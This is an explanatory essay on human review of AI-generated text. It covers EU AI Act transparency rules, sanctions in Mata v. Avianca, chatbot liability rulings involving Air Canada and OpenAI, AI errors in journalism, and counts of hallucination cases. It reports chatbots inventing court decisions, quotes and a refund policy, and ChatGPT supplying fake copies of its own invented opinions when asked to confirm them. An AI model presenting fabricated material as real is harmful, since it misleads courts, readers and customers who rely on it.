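The written standards are demanding, but the guidelines are not binding. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* noted of the draft version that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. PPC Land puts the possible penalty for publishers at 3 percent of turnover. A regulator can ask a publisher for evidence of its review, but a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an editor checked it, or the publisher ignored the rule. The guidelines also require a review process but set no minimum time for it and no limit on the errors that may remain.

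Article 50(4) doesn't cover most of what people read from chatbots. The European Commission says a news summary isn't published text if only the person who asked for it can see it. The Act therefore requires a label or an editor when a newspaper publishes an AI summary of a council meeting, but Article 50(4) requires neither when a resident gets the same summary from a chatbot.

### What lawyers have to check

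Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a court filing responsible for it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that this applies even if a legal research tool supplied a citation. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, but says that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, one American state has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

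The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes how lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the citations afterwards.

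The lawyers had asked ChatGPT, the source of the error, to confirm that the cases were real. Its copies of the opinions were more text from the same system, so the lawyers would have had to search court records to find out whether the cases existed.

Tools made for lawyers reduce this risk but don't remove it. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. In April 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used one such product, Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

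Some lawyers may not have set out to use AI. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A rule to look up every case before citing it would have caught the error, which a policy that regulated only chatbots would have missed.

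### Who answers for a chatbot's own statement

These duties fall on people who pass on a chatbot's statements. Courts have said less about when the company that runs the chatbot is liable to the person who reads those statements.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its website displayed. According to the French site SeniorActu, the airline's chatbot had invented a refund rule for a passenger travelling to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline then refused to honour it. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives a legal answer to the philosophical question of who is responsible for a chatbot's statements, at least when a company uses the chatbot to explain its own terms.

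In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim or published it. The passenger, by contrast, had relied on what he read and lost money.

Neither decision binds courts in other countries, so the two are limited evidence of how the law will develop. Neither case closely matches the situation of a voter who missed a deadline because of a general-purpose chatbot's answer. She relied on the answer, as the passenger did, but the chatbot wasn't describing its own company's rules, and it is hard to assign a monetary value to a lost vote.

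### Errors that reached newspaper readers

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of mishaps kept for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In one case, the New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quote from him. The reporter should have compared the quote with a recording or transcript, and an editor could have asked to see it. The quote may have passed because it sounded like him. Someone who knew Canadian politics well could have recognised the opinion and had less reason to check the wording.

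The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. Editors are normally responsible for finding out who a new writer is before running their work. The outlet said nothing had seemed suspicious until the writer sent an invoice with a different name on it. Editors may still be treating competent prose as a sign of a competent writer. The invoice exposed the fraud because a payment has to go to a real person, and someone could notice the mismatch without reading the column.

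Wired had caught a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard in much the same way in 2025. The magazine acknowledged that it had published her article without a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor. Wired therefore had the right procedures but didn't apply them here. A fact-checker who tried to call the people in the article would probably have found that they didn't exist.

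Better knowledge of the subject would have helped little in any of the three cases. The Times needed to compare one line with its source, the Mississippi Free Press needed to confirm an identity, and Wired needed to follow its own rules.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,334 court cases with hallucinated material on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 2,184 on 10 October. Most of the cases involved people who had no professional to check their filings. When Vaquill counted the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' share is still striking because they had a duty to check, and their yearly total rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

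The worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian database recorded 104 decisions in all of 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026. People representing themselves account for 83 percent of the Canadian decisions, and they may be using free chatbots rather than the improved tools Charlotin has in mind.

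Neither trend gives an error rate. The number of cases in such a database is roughly

$$C = N \times f \times d ,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $f$ is the share of them with fabricated material, and $d$ is the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision that the database finds. Only $C$ is known. Between the first and third quarters, $C$ fell by 19 percent. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by a fifth over that time and courts caught the same share of the bad ones, then $f$ fell by about a third. But if judges simply grew tired of writing about fake citations, $d$ fell and the filings may be as bad as ever. Some recent decisions may also not have reached the database yet.

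Counts for England and Wales depend heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 by late October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". When he had found 206, he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more. Both remarks are reasonable, since 2,334 is small compared with the number of documents courts receive in a year, and nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed.

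Press Gazette's list has the same limits. It also mixes fake authors, invented quotes and breaches of AI policies, even though an article that breaches a policy may contain no false statements. Courts are probably better than newspapers at catching fabrications, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case that hurts their client, while readers of a lifestyle column have no such reason to check its claims.

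### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

Critics of human review argue that its main function can be to give an organisation someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

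The objection is strong where a reviewer can't realistically do the job. Suppose a website gives one editor 60 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each. If an article contains 15 claims to check, at two minutes each, she can check four and has to guess about the other eleven. Her employer can work this out too, so if one of the eleven turns out to be false, it would be unfair to hold her mainly responsible, although her name is on the article. Even with more time she might miss errors, given how many faulty drafts doctors approved in the experiment on automation bias.

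It is much weaker against the lawyers in *Mata*. They had only a handful of cases to look up and could have done so quickly, and the judge objected mainly to what they did after others pointed out the problem. American appeals courts have since taken a similar view, indicating in two 2026 cases described by Vaquill that the lawyers would probably or possibly have received lighter penalties if they had been open about the problem. This gives lawyers a reason to report errors, an incentive that would serve little purpose if the system existed only to assign blame.

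The rules also place some responsibility on organizations. The judge in *Mata* fined the firm along with its lawyers, and the EU's guidelines allow a publishing company to hold editorial responsibility. That makes it harder for a company to shift the blame to a junior editor, but the company may then be responsible for a text that nobody there has read. Responsibility gives the company a motive to pay someone to check the text, but it does not replace the checking.

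### Comparing whole processes

Another objection is that human editors make mistakes too. Journalists misquote people and print old figures, and lawyers miscited cases long before ChatGPT. Yezza and colleagues describe a chatbot error that journalists may have contributed to. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", when he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." The wording probably came from several news outlets, which had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war.

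This is a fair objection to comparing a chatbot's draft with an ideal editor. The useful comparison is between complete ways of producing a text, such as a reporter with an editor, a model with an editor, and a model alone. The audits of public assistants don't provide this comparison because they didn't mark journalists' answers by the same rules.

The outcome probably depends on how a publisher uses the time it saves. If a model saves a reporter two hours of writing and she spends one of them checking facts, the article could be more accurate than before. If the publisher uses the two hours to publish three times as many articles, each one is likely to get less attention. Both cases involve AI drafting with human review, so a comparison that doesn't measure checking time could easily favour either side.

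Even if a chatbot and a newspaper made equally many errors, the newspaper's would be easier to find and correct. Everyone who reads a newspaper article sees the same text, so one reader who spots a mistake can get it fixed for everyone who comes later. A chatbot's answer is private and may be different the next time. If a chatbot gives a thousand poultry keepers the wrong rule in slightly different words, each of them has to find the mistake alone, and a later fix doesn't reach those who have already read the wrong answer.

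### What a reviewer needs

Some kinds of error take more work to check for than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in American court filings. The last column adds the check that each kind would require.

| Error | Share | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Look it up in court records |
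| The quotation isn't in the decision | 20% | Search the decision for the words |
| The case is real but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Read and understand the decision |

The first two mainly require access to sources. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A careful person without legal training could do much of this work. A misdescribed case is harder to catch because someone has to read the decision, which takes time, and know enough law to see that it doesn't support the argument.

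As software removes the fake cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that only an expert can find. In *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, Keckley (2026) reports a legal scholar's related warning that the risks of AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. A law firm that spends less on review because it sees fewer fake citations could therefore miss the errors that its software can't detect.

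Time, sources and expertise are of little use to a reviewer who can't stop a text. If an editor discovers at five o'clock that nobody can confirm a ballot deadline, but the article has to go out at six regardless, her discovery changes nothing. The EU guidelines require that reviewers have the authority to reject a text, but a manager can still punish them for using authority that their job description grants. The number of drafts reviewers have stopped gives some indication of whether they can use that authority, but a low number could also mean that the drafts were good, so it would help to ask what happened to the last reviewer who refused to sign off on one.
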